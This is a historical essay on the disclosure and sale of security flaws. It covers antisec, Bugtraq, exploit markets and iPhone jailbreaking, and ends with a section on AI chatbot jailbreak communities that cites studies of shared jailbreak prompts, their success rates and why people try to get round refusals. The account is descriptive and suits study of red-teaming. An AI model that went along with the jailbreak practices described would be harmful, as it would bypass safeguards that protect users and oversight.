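Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, called full disclosure "a necessary evil" and doubted that any closed group could contain knowledge of flaws (Levy, 2001). When programmers repair open-source software, anyone can read the new version and work out what was wrong with the old one. Levy had a commercial interest in disclosure, as he was also chief technology officer of SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, but the technical point is sound.

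*Anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack* adds that if hackers shared flaws only with each other, administrators could no longer show the boss his own cracked password, which was their best argument for a bigger budget.

Companies wanted less publication too. In November 2001 Microsoft and five security firms, including @stake, announced a joint policy of limiting disclosure, as Poulsen (2001) reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*. The hacker Steve Manzuik, known as HellNbak, had already called on researchers to flood vendors with bug reports to show the world what it would miss. *'White Hat' Hackers Threaten Information Anarchy* (Webster, 2001) reported his appeal. Microsoft and antisec both disliked the publication of flaws on Bugtraq, but antisec wanted hackers to keep the flaws they found instead of handing them over as Microsoft wanted.

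On 11 July 2002 Len Rose announced an unmoderated mailing list called Full-Disclosure. In *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002), he complained that Bugtraq had changed for the worse since Scott Chasin handed it over. Six days later the antivirus company Symantec announced that it was buying SecurityFocus, and Bugtraq with it, for about $75 million in cash. Rose's complaint was therefore about how Bugtraq was already being run, not about the sale. According to Virus Bulletin's *Bugs galore* (2002), contributors created a different list, Bugdev, in response to Symantec's purchase.

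Both sides still had reasons to dislike SecurityFocus's sale to Symantec. *Will Symantec Keep SecurityFocus' Disclosure Policy?* reports fears that Bugtraq would lose its editorial independence, and notes that antivirus companies had a reputation for exaggerating threats to boost sales. SecurityFocus assured readers that the list's character would not change, but added that Symantec believed in "responsible" disclosure. On Full-Disclosure, Stevenson (2002), in *Symantec Buys SecurityFocus, among others*, sarcastically remarked that it was nice of the community to let large companies profit from its exploits. When another reader asked what @stake charged for its consultants, Wysopal (2002), formerly known as Weld Pond, replied that a firm which publishes its research contributes "to the pool that we drink out of".

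Bugtraq survived under Symantec. The list was still running in 2014, according to eWeek, and its operators announced its closure only in SecurityFocus' *BugTraq Shutdown* (2021), after Symantec's assets had changed hands. Full-Disclosure also did well, carrying more than 91,500 posts under its administrator, John Cartwright, before he shut it down in March 2014. Fyodor, who restarted the list within days, wrote in *Full Disclosure Mailing List* (2014) that Cartwright had fought off legal threats from both vendors and researchers. In his farewell, Cartwright called computer security "an industry that should never have become an industry", a view he shared with antisec even though he had spent twelve years helping people publish.

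### Project Mayhem

In early summer 2002, a group called ~el8 used its electronic magazine to announce "pr0jekt MAYHeM", named after a campaign in the film *Fight Club*. Its members promised to end the security community. They broke into the accounts of people who published flaws or worked in the industry, then printed their emails and files to amuse readers.

*White-Hat Hate Crimes on the Rise* (McWilliams, 2002) named several of the victims, including Ryan Russell, an analyst at SecurityFocus, and Shane Macaulay, a member of the Honeynet Project research group. Output printed in the magazine suggested that the attackers had also used an account belonging to Theo de Raadt, a founder of the OpenBSD operating system. ~el8 also targeted the underground, leaking emails that suggested a member of ADM was consulting for the US military.

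Manzuik told McWilliams that hackers had feuded before, but that these attackers were not script kiddies. Supporters of ~el8 gladly made the same point, because a security expert who could not protect his own email looked like a fraud. The Phrack High Council took over a chat channel and joined in, and some of its members threatened that white hats who kept publishing would be "hunted down". Goerzen describes how racism, misogyny and calls for violence then drowned out whatever serious criticism the movement had made.

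Probably few people stopped publishing as a result. One victim, Christopher Abad of Qualys, said the attack had made him "realize the errors of my ways", though he may have been joking. Eric Hines, founder of Fate Research Labs, said attackers had knocked its website offline right after it published an advisory. He refused to keep flaws secret, and predicted that his attackers would one day have mortgages and take jobs in the security industry. James (2002), in *An urgent warning to all concerning ~el8 / project mayhem*, complained that researchers who published now faced lawsuits from one side and attacks from the other, almost certainly with tools the researchers had written themselves. According to Goerzen, ~el8 and its allies broke into so many skilled hackers' systems that being a target became almost a credential. Some onlookers thought the fear was helping security firms find customers.

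The name reappeared in July 2009, when attackers calling themselves the Anti-sec movement replaced pictures on the image-hosting site ImageShack with a manifesto against full disclosure. WeLiveSecurity's *Orwell double think and anti sec* (2009) called the incident a bizarre little story. Days later, someone using the name "Ant-Sec" wrote to the operators of a hacking forum and of milw0rm, a public archive of exploits. RandallM (2009) reproduced the message in *Full-Disclosure Digest, Vol 53, Issue 22*. The sender accused white hats of using scare tactics to sell firewalls and antivirus software, and declared war on "free discussion on hacking related topics", which went well beyond the policy of 2001. It is unclear whether these attackers knew any of the original members.

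Later hackers used the antisec name without the movement's secrecy. In 2011 the collective Anonymous attacked security contractors under the title Operation Antisec. The hacker Phineas Fisher, who leaked the files of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2015, put the tag "#antisec" in a guide for imitators. Fisher also claimed to have used many flaws that others had published, which would have made Fisher a script kiddie by the standards of 2001.

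### Selling something you cannot show

While antisec's supporters hoarded flaws or argued about doing so, other hackers had started to sell theirs. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) described what happened when a researcher tried to sell a lawful buyer a zero-day exploit, one that works because no patch exists yet. Charlie Miller had spent five years at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and worked for the firm Independent Security Evaluators. He found no public price list, so he collected figures from press reports and people in the trade.

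| What was for sale | Price | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Some exploits" | $200,000–250,000 | A government official, on what some people pay |
| A significant, reliable exploit | $125,000 | Adriel Desautels of the broker SNOsoft |
| An Internet Explorer exploit | $60,000–120,000 | The researcher H.D. Moore |
| A Windows Vista exploit | $50,000 | An employee of the antivirus company Trend Micro |
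| Flaws bought by the Zero Day Initiative and iDefense | $2,000–10,000 | An employee of the security firm SecureWorks |
| A Microsoft Excel flaw | At least $1,200 | Bidding on eBay, before eBay removed the auction |
| A flaw in Mozilla's software | $500 | Mozilla's own bug bounty |

Most of these figures are hearsay, and only some of the payments bought exclusive rights. Miller could say only that a fair price for an Internet Explorer flaw might be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. In a talk that June, he asked whether iDefense's latest offer of $16,000 to $24,000 for a flaw in certain widely used server programs was a good deal, which few sellers could have known.

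The seller's main difficulty is proving that the flaw exists without revealing enough for the buyer to find it. In Miller's example, the seller of a flaw in a file-transfer program reveals only the program's name, the general type of error and that an attacker needs no password. A competent buyer can then search the small part of the program that runs before anyone logs in, and find the flaw without paying. If the seller demonstrates the attack on the buyer's computer, the buyer can record it, but if he uses his own computer, the buyer may suspect that he has tampered with it. The buyer can also decline the offer and sell the flaw as its own discovery. Meanwhile, somebody else may publish the flaw at any time and make it worthless.

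Miller suggested a few ways for a seller to avoid being cheated. The two sides could meet and install the buyer's copy of the software on the seller's computer, which the seller would attack over a cable and then take home. The seller could also publish a hash, a short code computed from the exploit, which would let him prove later that he had the exploit without giving it away. As a last resort, he could threaten to publish the flaw, which would make it worthless to a buyer who had stolen it. This threat used full disclosure, which Bugtraq's supporters had seen as a way to protect users, to protect the seller.

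Buyers had a problem too, because a seller who sold exclusive rights to a bug still knew about it and could only promise not to tell anyone else. The largest payments required exclusive rights, so buyers were paying partly for that promise.

Miller had made one sale himself. In June 2005 he found a flaw in a common Linux program. That November he submitted it to the NSA for review, and a legal dispute over whether it was classified lasted until 27 July 2006. He offered it to the government that day through a friend's company, which took 10%. One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000. He told Greenberg (2007), in *Now you can SELL security flaw*, that the man on the phone agreed immediately, which made him suspect he had asked for too little.

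The deal depended on the exploit working against one particular version of Linux, so he handed it over for testing and waited. After two weeks he grew nervous. To help the secret sale, he posted a hash of the exploit to Full-Disclosure, a mailing list founded to publish flaws. He hid the hash in a bogus message saying he was looking for "Gobbles", a pseudonymous prankster who had once hijacked antisec's website. He then accepted $50,000 with no conditions, and the cheque arrived in September.

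His second attempt failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance asked for help selling a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint, which Miller guessed was worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. The Register's *Zero-day sales not 'fair'* (2007) reports that he negotiated one company's offer up to $12,000, but Microsoft released a fix before the deal closed. The fix came 24 days after his acquaintance had found the flaw. Miller took this as evidence that the market was slow, but it also weakens antisec's example of a hypothetical hacker whose secret stays safe for years.

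### "No More Free Bugs"

Miller took his complaint further in March 2009. At CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver, he, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced that in most cases they would no longer report flaws to vendors for free. Fisher (2009), in *No more free bugs for software vendors*, explains how the old arrangement had worked. Some researchers had day jobs and looked for flaws on the side, while security companies let their experts do it because the findings were good publicity. Software makers paid nothing for the results of days or weeks of skilled work.

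When an interviewer asked Miller whether he had considered reporting a flaw in Apple's Safari browser, he answered, "I never give up free bugs." He argued that the work had value because Apple paid its own staff to do it. SensePost's *Like deja-vu (all over again)* compared the "No More Free Bugs" campaign with anti.security.is and quoted Ross Thomas of the antivirus company Sophos, who thought Miller was "breathtakingly cavalier" about the safety of other people's data.

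Miller rejected the comparison. In *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, he told a mailing list that he was "all for responsible disclosure" and wanted those who did it to be rewarded (Miller, 2009). He argued that if vendors paid, more people would look for flaws and report them, which would make the public safer. He had a point, since Digit had scorned companies that bought exploits, while Miller wanted many more of them. But until vendors agreed to pay, both campaigns asked hackers to do much the same thing, which was to withhold flaws from vendors.

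Julien Tinnes, another researcher, asked him whether the aim was simply to push prices up. Tinnes could understand why someone would sell a flaw to the Zero Day Initiative, but could not see how the public would benefit if everybody did. Joanna Rutkowska (2009), also a researcher, thought the boycott would fail because she saw no reason for vendors to start paying if researchers stopped reporting flaws, except perhaps if many of those researchers turned to crime.

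In reply, Miller conceded that the campaign might not help, but said that if honest researchers stopped reporting flaws while criminals kept searching for them, attacks would increase and vendors would suffer. This is the weakest part of his case, because the vendors' customers would suffer first. He preferred a milder solution, in which the big vendors would pay into a fund, perhaps held by CERT, to reward independent researchers. Tinnes also thought it was a good idea for companies to offer bounties, so the two men disagreed mainly about whether researchers should withhold flaws to get them.

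Many vendors did come to pay for bugs. Ryan Ellis, in the same collection as Goerzen's essay, counts Google, Facebook and the US Department of Defense among hundreds of organisations that now run bug bounties. It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to this, since Netscape had offered $1,000 for a flaw as early as 1995.

### Jobs, beliefs and buyers

Employers caused some of the silence, but less than the charge of selling out implies. The NSA's review kept Miller from offering his flaw to anyone for almost nine months after he submitted it, and @stake was one of the firms that agreed with Microsoft to publish less. But security companies also had a good reason to let their staff publish, since the findings advertised the company, and ~el8 went after white hats largely because they would not stop publishing.

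Antisec was the loudest campaign against publishing security flaws, but it probably had the least effect. Its supporters failed to shut down Bugtraq or Full-Disclosure, and nobody knows how many flaws they kept secret. Digit's account suggests that he and his friends would have hoarded theirs even without a manifesto.

Money mattered more, but its effect depended on what the buyer wanted to do with the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative bought 82 flaws in 2006 and disclosed 57 of them, so a sale to it often ended in publication. Miller noted that such programmes paid far less than a seller might get elsewhere. The top buyers paid more partly because they wanted exploits that worked reliably, but buyers who meant to use a flaw were also paying to keep it from the vendor. Christopher Soghoian, a critic of the trade, argued in 2012 that software companies could never outbid the NSA (Cluley, 2012,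 *Google and Microsoft can’t outbid the US govt*). If he was right, vendors could not buy up every flaw with bounties, even before brokers began offering a million dollars for a single phone exploit.

Bambaata goes further in *Bambaata speaks from the past*. Writing under a pseudonym, he says his own company developed attack tools. He asks what happened to the people who once preached responsible disclosure and answers, "They’ve gone silent, because that’s where the dough is at." He names nobody, offers no evidence, and is obviously bitter towards former friends. Still, he describes the kind of bargain that Miller had documented from the inside.

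Miller was paid to keep quiet about one flaw, but he went on criticising software companies and published his prices, dates and mistakes. His paper does not name the Linux program or the agency that paid him.

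## iPhone jailbreakers: jobs, bounties and fewer public releases

An iPhone normally runs only software that Apple has approved. A jailbreak exploits flaws in its operating system, iOS, to remove that restriction. AI jailbreaking takes its name from this practice. Unlike Miller, who had to look for a buyer in secret, iPhone jailbreakers began by giving the flaws they found for free to anyone who wanted, for example, to put a game on their phone.

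### Why a free jailbreak did not last

The first iPhone went on sale in 2007 without an App Store, games or copy and paste, and American owners could use it only on AT&T's network. Vice's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, which draws on interviews with jailbreakers and former Apple staff, describes hackers who mostly wanted a better phone. David Wang, a student who could not afford an iPhone, hoped to turn the cheaper iPod Touch into one. He worked out how others had broken in and posted 74-step instructions for Windows users. By October 2007 anyone could jailbreak an iPhone by opening the website JailbreakMe in the phone's browser, and pranksters did so on display phones in Apple's shops.

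Jailbreaking brought in some money from early on. In February 2008 Jay Freeman opened Cydia, a store for unapproved software, before Apple had its own store. He said in 2011 that Cydia had 4.5 million weekly users and took in $250,000 a year, most of which went back into the jailbreaking scene. The iPhone Dev Team, a leading group of jailbreakers with no official link to Apple, relied on donations and outside jobs.

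Each public release also contained a working attack, which Apple's engineers could study to close the flaws in the next update. Version 3.0 of JailbreakMe came out on 5 July 2011, and Apple issued a fix ten days later. In 2013 a jailbreak called evasi0n used six exploits, and Apple blocked four of them within six weeks. Owners who wanted to keep their jailbreak had to skip the update, and the hackers had to find new flaws.

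The jailbreakers were therefore practising full disclosure, although most of them wanted to remove the phone's restrictions rather than warn its users. As with any full disclosure, attackers could reuse the published exploits. Two former Apple employees told Vice that attackers had copied one version of JailbreakMe and changed only the last step, so that it installed their own program instead of Cydia.

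### Nicholas Allegra at Apple

Nicholas Allegra, known as comex, wrote the 2010 and 2011 versions of JailbreakMe. He also supplied a patch for one especially serious flaw, according to eWeek's *Nicholas Allegra 'Comex'* (2011). When Forbes identified him in August 2011, he was 19, on leave from Brown University and looking for an internship. In that profile, quoted by MacRumors (2011), he called himself an Apple "fanboy" and said he wrote jailbreaks mainly for the challenge. Freeman, by contrast, talked about fighting "the corporate overlord".

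Later that month Allegra announced that he would start an internship at Apple. In a message reproduced in MacRumors' *Comex, the Hacker Behind JailbreakMe.com, Hired as Apple Intern* (2011), he wrote that jailbreaking had been fun but that he had "been getting bored". The Next Web (2011) reported that he would no longer work in the jailbreaking scene, and that many people saw this as a win for Apple.

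Allegra had taken Apple's money and stopped publishing, so two parts of the charge of selling out were true of him. There is only indirect evidence on the third part, that he lost his freedom to criticise Apple. Former employees who spoke to Vice in 2017 asked for anonymity because their NDAs still bound them. But Allegra was bored before he started at Apple, and might have given up jailbreaking anyway. The job ended over a missed email, according to Xataka On's *A 19-Year-Old Hacked an iPhone and Got Hired by Apple*. His pseudonym reappears among the many credits of Electra, a free jailbreak released in January 2018.

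After MuscleNerd, the Dev Team's unofficial spokesman, toured Apple's offices, The Next Web also wondered whether the company had won him over. Apparently it had not, because in February 2013 he, Wang and two others released the evasi0n jailbreak, which people downloaded more than seven million times in four days.

At least one jailbreaker seems to have worked for Apple at the same time. Ben Byer, known as bushing, was a core member of the Dev Team. He joined Apple as a security engineer in 2006, according to an online profile, and a former colleague confirmed that he worked there. Wang told Vice that the team learned of his Apple job only later. It is not clear whether Apple knew about his jailbreaking.

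### George Hotz at Facebook and Google

George Hotz, known as geohot, became famous in August 2007, at 17, for freeing an iPhone from AT&T's network after 500 hours of work. This is called unlocking and is not strictly a jailbreak. He traded the phone to a businessman for a sports car. Hotz released several true jailbreaks in 2009 and 2010, then published a way into Sony's PlayStation 3.

Sony sued Hotz, and they settled in April 2011, with Hotz essentially agreeing not to hack any other Sony products, according to Communications of the ACM. Apple had called jailbreaking illegal in 2009 but never sued a jailbreaker, and American regulators exempted it from the relevant copyright rule in 2010. The clearest restriction on what Hotz could publish therefore came from the Sony lawsuit, and he received no salary for accepting it.

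That June, Facebook confirmed that it had hired Hotz, according to *Facebook hires iPhone, PS3 hacker 'Geohot'* (2011). A reader in Slashdot's *Geohot Joins Facebook As Product Developer* asked, "Has he sold out or what?" but also thought he should take the money while he could. The accusation does not fit very well, because Hotz was known for breaking Apple's and Sony's products, not Facebook's, and he told The New Yorker in 2012 that he hacked out of boredom rather than ideology.

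In 2014 he won $150,000 in a Google contest for a flaw in its Chrome browser. Google's Chris Evans then offered him a place on a new team, Project Zero, which he joined as an intern. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *PS3 hacker GeoHot joins Google*, the team looks for flaws in popular software from any company. Google was therefore paying people to find flaws in its competitors' products, and Project Zero routinely published them.

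### The price of a jailbreak

Zerodium, a new exploit broker, offered $1 million for a jailbreak of iOS 9 on 21 September 2015, as Hackett (2015) reported that day in *Jailbreaks wanted*. The terms, which Zeus News reproduces, named "jailbreak developers" among the intended participants. The jailbreak had to start from the browser, survive a restart and be exclusive to Zerodium. The company set aside $3 million, enough for three winners.

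Zerodium announced on 2 November that one team had won the $1 million bounty. According to MacRumors' *Browser-Based iOS 9.1/9.2 Jailbreak Wins $1M Bounty* (2015), the company would provide the exploit to its corporate and government customers. In 2011, Allegra had given away a jailbreak that met the same technical description for the version of iOS current at the time.

During Zerodium's contest, a Chinese group called Pangu released a free jailbreak for iOS 9, according to SecurityWeek's *iOS 9.1 Jailbreak Earns Hackers $1 Million Bounty*. Apple fixed the flaws it used within a week. Zerodium's customers had good reason to pay for a private jailbreak, since Apple could not download it to find and fix the flaws.

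Apple had no bug bounty until 4 August 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the program would start with about two dozen invited researchers, chosen from people who had already helped Apple without pay. The highest reward, $200,000, was for flaws in the firmware that checks software when the phone starts up. Gruber (2016) pointed out that such flaws are particularly useful for jailbreaks. SecureMac's *Ivan Krstic Announces Bug Bounty Program* (2016) lists lower maximums for the other categories, including $50,000 for running code with the privileges of the kernel, the core of the operating system.

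These sums did not impress the people invited. A year later, Motherboard, Vice's technology site, interviewed several members anonymously, and none of them had yet reported a flaw. Nikias Bassen, one of the four makers of evasi0n, had joined the programme and worked for the security company Zimperium. He said in MacRumors' *Security Researchers Don't Think Apple Pays Enough for Bug Bounties* (2017) that nobody who was in it just for the money would give bugs directly to Apple.

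Apple opened its bounty to everyone in 2020 and has raised its rates considerably since, with new maximums taking effect in November 2025. Apple says it has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers, an average of roughly $44,000 each, and several reports earned $500,000.

| Buyer and date | What the buyer wanted | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, 2015 | An exclusive jailbreak that starts from the browser | $1 million |
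| Apple, 2016 | A flaw in the start-up firmware | $200,000 |
| Apple, before November 2025 | A remote attack that needs one click from the user | $250,000 |
| Apple, from November 2025 | The same | $1 million |
| Apple, before November 2025 | A remote attack that needs no action from the user | $1 million |
| Apple, from November 2025 | The same | $2 million |

Bonuses can bring the last figure above $5 million. The one-click attack is the closest item on Apple's list to what Zerodium bought, so Apple took about ten years to match that offer. The comparison is rough because Zerodium required exclusive rights and a jailbreak that survived a restart.

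Researchers complained about how Apple treated them as well as about money. The Washington Post reported that people who found Apple's bounty programme unfriendly had sold flaws to government agencies and hacking companies, or published them without telling Apple. The bounty was supposed to prevent both. For people waiting for a jailbreak, it made little difference whether a hacker sold a flaw to Apple or to Zerodium, since neither sale produced a tool.

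### How often free jailbreaks appeared

In January 2017, the Italian hacker Luca Todesco released a public jailbreak for iOS 10.2. Vice wrongly reported later that year that the last public jailbreak was the one for iOS 9.3.3, released in July 2016. The number of free tools released each year has fluctuated rather than fallen steadily. Hackers released two or three main ones for iPhones each year from 2012 to 2016, then six a year in 2017 and 2018. Since then they have usually released two a year, with five in 2022 and none in 2025.

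The larger change is in what the tools could do. Three of the five from 2022 worked only on models about ten years old. Pangu's jailbreak for iOS 9 came out 28 days after the system's release. The first jailbreak for iOS 26 took 326 days, arriving on 7 August 2026, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). Dopamine 3.0, by Lars Fröder, works only on the first two releases of iOS 26, on phones with chips from 2018 and 2019. Apple released iOS 27 five weeks after the tool came out.

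A free exploit called checkm8 kept the hobby going for years. A researcher called axi0mX published it on 27 September 2019 for every iPhone from the 4S to the X. It attacks the first code the phone runs, which Apple cannot change with an update because it is built into the chip. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) called it the first public exploit of this type since 2010, when Hotz released one for the iPhone 4. Apple's 2016 price list offered its highest reward for flaws in start-up firmware, the kind that checkm8 exploits.

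Within hours, the security company Trail of Bits published *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), which urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy a newer iPhone and noted that Apple was still selling a vulnerable model, the iPhone 8. The danger was limited because, as CERT/CC explained, an attacker needed to connect the phone to a computer, and the effect disappeared when the phone restarted. Full disclosure usually puts pressure on a vendor to issue a patch, but no patch was possible here, so owners could only replace the phone or choose a stronger passcode.

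In November 2019 a team including axi0mX, Todesco and Bassen turned the checkm8 exploit into checkra1n, a free jailbreak. Todesco had announced in January 2017 that he was giving up public jailbreaks. Bassen, who worked in security, had told reporters two years before the release that hackers could earn more by selling elsewhere than to Apple. Both still helped publish checkra1n. Hackers have since found another way to break into iPhones over a cable, and Cyber Security News reports that researchers used it in 2026 to run a jailbroken iOS 27 on an iPhone 11 Pro.

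### Jobs, features, defences and sales

Hiring explains less of the decline in public jailbreaks than Allegra's story suggests. Other groups produced jailbreaks soon after he left, and the busiest years came long afterwards. One former Apple employee told Vice that many jailbreakers were young people with spare time who then needed a job. Some would have stopped jailbreaking no matter who employed them.

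The effect of hiring researchers on public jailbreaks also depended on the employer. Six of the twelve tools from 2017 and 2018 built on exploits published by Ian Beer, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, and he is credited among their developers. By paying him, Google therefore helped produce free jailbreaks of Apple's phones. Allegra's move to Apple hindered free jailbreaks, at least for a while.

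Apple also gave users fewer reasons to jailbreak by adding quick settings, third-party keyboards and a dark mode, which resembled earlier jailbreak add-ons. Freeman said in 2017 that people used to get "killer features" and now got a minor modification, and that he no longer recommended jailbreaking, because of the security risk. He described a spiral in which fewer users attracted fewer developers, leaving users with less to install. European rules have since forced Apple to open the iPhone a little further, and Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs a jailbreak.

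This explains the loss of users better than it explains the loss of free exploits. Todesco complained in December 2016 that people bombarded hackers like him with requests for the next jailbreak, so demand had outlasted supply. iDownloadBlog's *With iOS 26 over the horizon*, an opinion piece on a site devoted to jailbreaking, dates the steepest loss of interest to the release of iOS 18, when iOS 17 still had no jailbreak. By that account, many users left because they had nothing to install.

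Better defences and high prices probably did more to reduce public releases, though their effects are hard to separate. In 2016 Apple's head of security, Ivan Krstić, said that a jailbreak required between five and ten distinct flaws. A hacker who released one for free revealed all of them to Apple, and Freeman observed that jailbreaks which once worked for months now stopped working almost at once. The difficulty of finding so many flaws also made a working set valuable to buyers. iVerify, a phone security company, says this complexity moved the work from public jailbreakers to commercial firms that kept their techniques secret.

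Some people could still jailbreak the newest iPhones, so stronger defences alone cannot explain why public releases became rarer. Todesco jailbroke the iPhone 7 within hours of receiving it in 2016. He posted a video but did not release the method, which Vice thought might be worth up to $1 million. He blamed his retirement on the "idiocy" of the jailbreak community and did not mention money, though he almost certainly knew how much such a method could sell for.

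A security company called Calif did much the same ten years later. Martin (2026) reported in *L'iPhone Duo déjà jailbreaké sous iOS 27.1 !* on 23 October that Calif had jailbroken Apple's new folding phone within hours of its launch. Earlier in the year, Calif had used an Anthropic model to help build an exploit for Apple's newest Mac chip in five days, according to TechRadar, so AI may be making this work cheaper. The iPhone jailbreak combines an escape from the restrictions on apps with a way past a memory protection called SPTM. Apple offers a bounty of up to $500,000 for this kind of attack. Calif posted videos of the jailbreak, which also advertise its skills, but had not released a tool.

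## AI jailbreak communities on Reddit, Discord and X

A chatbot jailbreak, unlike an iPhone jailbreak, is usually just text, so anyone who sees a screenshot of one can type it out. People began posting such screenshots as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Inie and colleagues write that whenever another large technology company released a chatbot, somebody showed its failures in public within hours.

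### Screenshots on Twitter

The first jailbreakers gathered mainly on Twitter, which became X in 2023. One of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed that winter estimated the active group at "maybe at most like a dozen people", who also talked in group chats. When somebody posted something weird, the others would copy the idea or play with it, which reminded him of improvised comedy.

The researchers approached the people who posted most and asked each of them for more names, so their findings describe a well-connected core rather than the many people who tried a jailbreak once. One of the three researchers, Stray, was also an interviewee, which gave the team inside knowledge but less distance from the community it was studying.

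Most of the interviewees jailbroke chatbots in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described a sort of trance in which he spent an hour or two on a question he had not planned to ask. Many were also worried. One wanted people to see that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have his technology under control, because a clever opponent could make the safeguards "break down immediately".

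Newcomers had no manual, so they learned by trying what they saw in other people's screenshots and then changing it. They had to keep reading because companies kept blocking what worked. A widely shared post brought some standing. One interviewee had reached about 100,000 people with a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of Chaucer. Others earned respect by collecting and explaining examples, and they were careful to give credit. One person who compiled a round-up insisted that most of its contents came from other people.

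Companies benefited from this work without paying for it. Few had staff who tested chatbots this way, and their developers used the public collections to find vulnerabilities. One professional tester admitted that their team had set aside its academic methods and started over by doing what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing. Software vendors had received similar free help until Miller and his friends objected, but the jailbreakers were mostly doing it for fun.

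Some interviewees already had careers in mind. "I want somebody to hire me to do this," one said. Others already had such jobs. The interviewees' employers included Microsoft, Google and the AI company Scale AI, and there was already a private Slack group only for professional red teamers. Most interviewees also let the researchers thank them by name, which few members of the 1990s underground would have done. Some jailbreakers were hobbyists who turned professional, but professionals were part of the scene from its first weeks.

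### Prompts on Reddit, Discord and collection sites

Twitter was a good place to share a funny screenshot, while Reddit users posted whole prompts, tagged as jailbreaks, for others to copy. A beginner could paste one into ChatGPT and then join the comments, which were often about whether the prompt worked. A forum devoted to the subject, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, attracted 12,800 members in its first six months.

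Discord is made up of chat groups called servers, which people join through invitation links. Some servers had channels for collecting prompts, and members could discuss the prompts as they tried them. Websites also gathered prompts from many places. On one of them, Jailbreak Chat, visitors voted on which prompts worked. Its creator later went to work for Anthropic.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the fullest count of this period in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, based mostly on the labels users gave them. The six servers do not include two with closer ties to paid work: BASI, which belongs to the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, and the server of Gray Swan, a company that runs jailbreaking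 contests with prizes.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one, so the researchers conclude that most contributors were amateurs. Another 28 accounts kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The busiest shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models. So, as on Twitter, a small number of persistent people did much of the development.

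Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of prompts that a program grouped by similar wording, not groups of people. Nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. These lasted 42 days on average and were shared by only two accounts. The 11 larger clusters lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts each. People seem to have dropped most jailbreaks quickly and worked on variations of a few that succeeded.

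Jailbreak sharing moved from Reddit and Discord to websites during 2023. Until August, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. New jailbreaks still tended to appear on Reddit or Discord first and took 23 days on average to reach the websites. The researchers attribute the shift to website users starting to package jailbreaks with models as a kind of service, while Reddit and Discord served more to advertise them. One site, FlowGPT, held 405 of the 509 jailbreaks from websites, so the shift may reflect its popularity more than a general change of habit.

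For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues used software to monitor Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and the code-sharing site GitHub from January to May 2025. They found 198 different jailbreaks.

| Where the researchers found jailbreaks | December 2022–December 2023 | January–May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 425 (30%) | 62 (31%) |
| Discord | 469 (33%) | 85 (43%) |
| Prompt websites | 509 (36%) | Not searched |
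| GitHub | Not searched | 36 (18%) |
| Security forums | Not searched | 15 (8%) |
| Public datasets | 2 (under 1%) | Not searched |
| X | Not searched | Searched, but no share given |

The two columns do not show a trend, because the researchers searched different places. Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord's 43% as its share of "first-seen" jailbreaks, but they analysed a single snapshot, and a jailbreak that their software first detected on Discord may have appeared elsewhere earlier. The three Reddit forums they say they watched do not include r/ChatGPTJailbreak, so Reddit's share is probably too low. Neither team gives a figure for X, where the scene began.

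Gasmi and colleagues tried 71 altered versions of each jailbreak on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2% of the attempts worked. Jailbreaks from Discord worked most often, at 2.8%, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. The researchers attribute this to Discord's live conversation, where people can improve an attack together. This is plausible and fits what Inie and colleagues heard about group chats, but the differences are small by Gasmi and colleagues' own measure.

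### Jailbreaking by people outside the forums

Most people who have tried to get round a chatbot's refusal have probably never visited these forums. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed British adults in June and July 2024. They screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 people, 36% of whom used a chatbot at least once a week, and analysed full answers from 906 of these regular users.

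The questionnaire asked whether the chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the person had tried to make it produce what it had intentionally refused to give. The questions avoided the word "jailbreak", which many respondents might not have applied to themselves. About a quarter of the regular users had tried to get around a refusal, 114 of them once and 117 several times. If the sample is sound, roughly one British adult in eleven had tried this by the summer of 2024. By comparison, only 803 accounts posted a jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' data for 2023.

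The motives were much like those of the enthusiasts, except that more people simply wanted an answer. People tried jailbreaks to explore the chatbot's limits (129), for entertainment (121) or to get specific information (120), and some gave more than one reason. One was writing a book and wanted a gory scene that the chatbot would not describe. Another was sure the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Women made up 42% of the regular users but only 26% of those who had tried a jailbreak.

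This very broad definition of jailbreaking includes failed attempts and might include merely rephrasing a question after a refusal. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most cases better. Their survey shows that a great many people have a reason to want a working jailbreak, so a forum that supplied them could grow quickly. It doesn't show that millions of people have the skills AI companies pay for.

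### Whether to post, hoard or report

Members of the scene disagreed about what to do with a working jailbreak. The man who wrote the round-up mentioned above wanted the public to see how weak the safeguards were. A critic told him that by publicising jailbreaks he was turning them into a new passion, and wished he had never written the piece. This was the only negative feedback anyone reported to Inie and colleagues. At the start of 2023, then, the people at the centre of the scene largely took open posting for granted.

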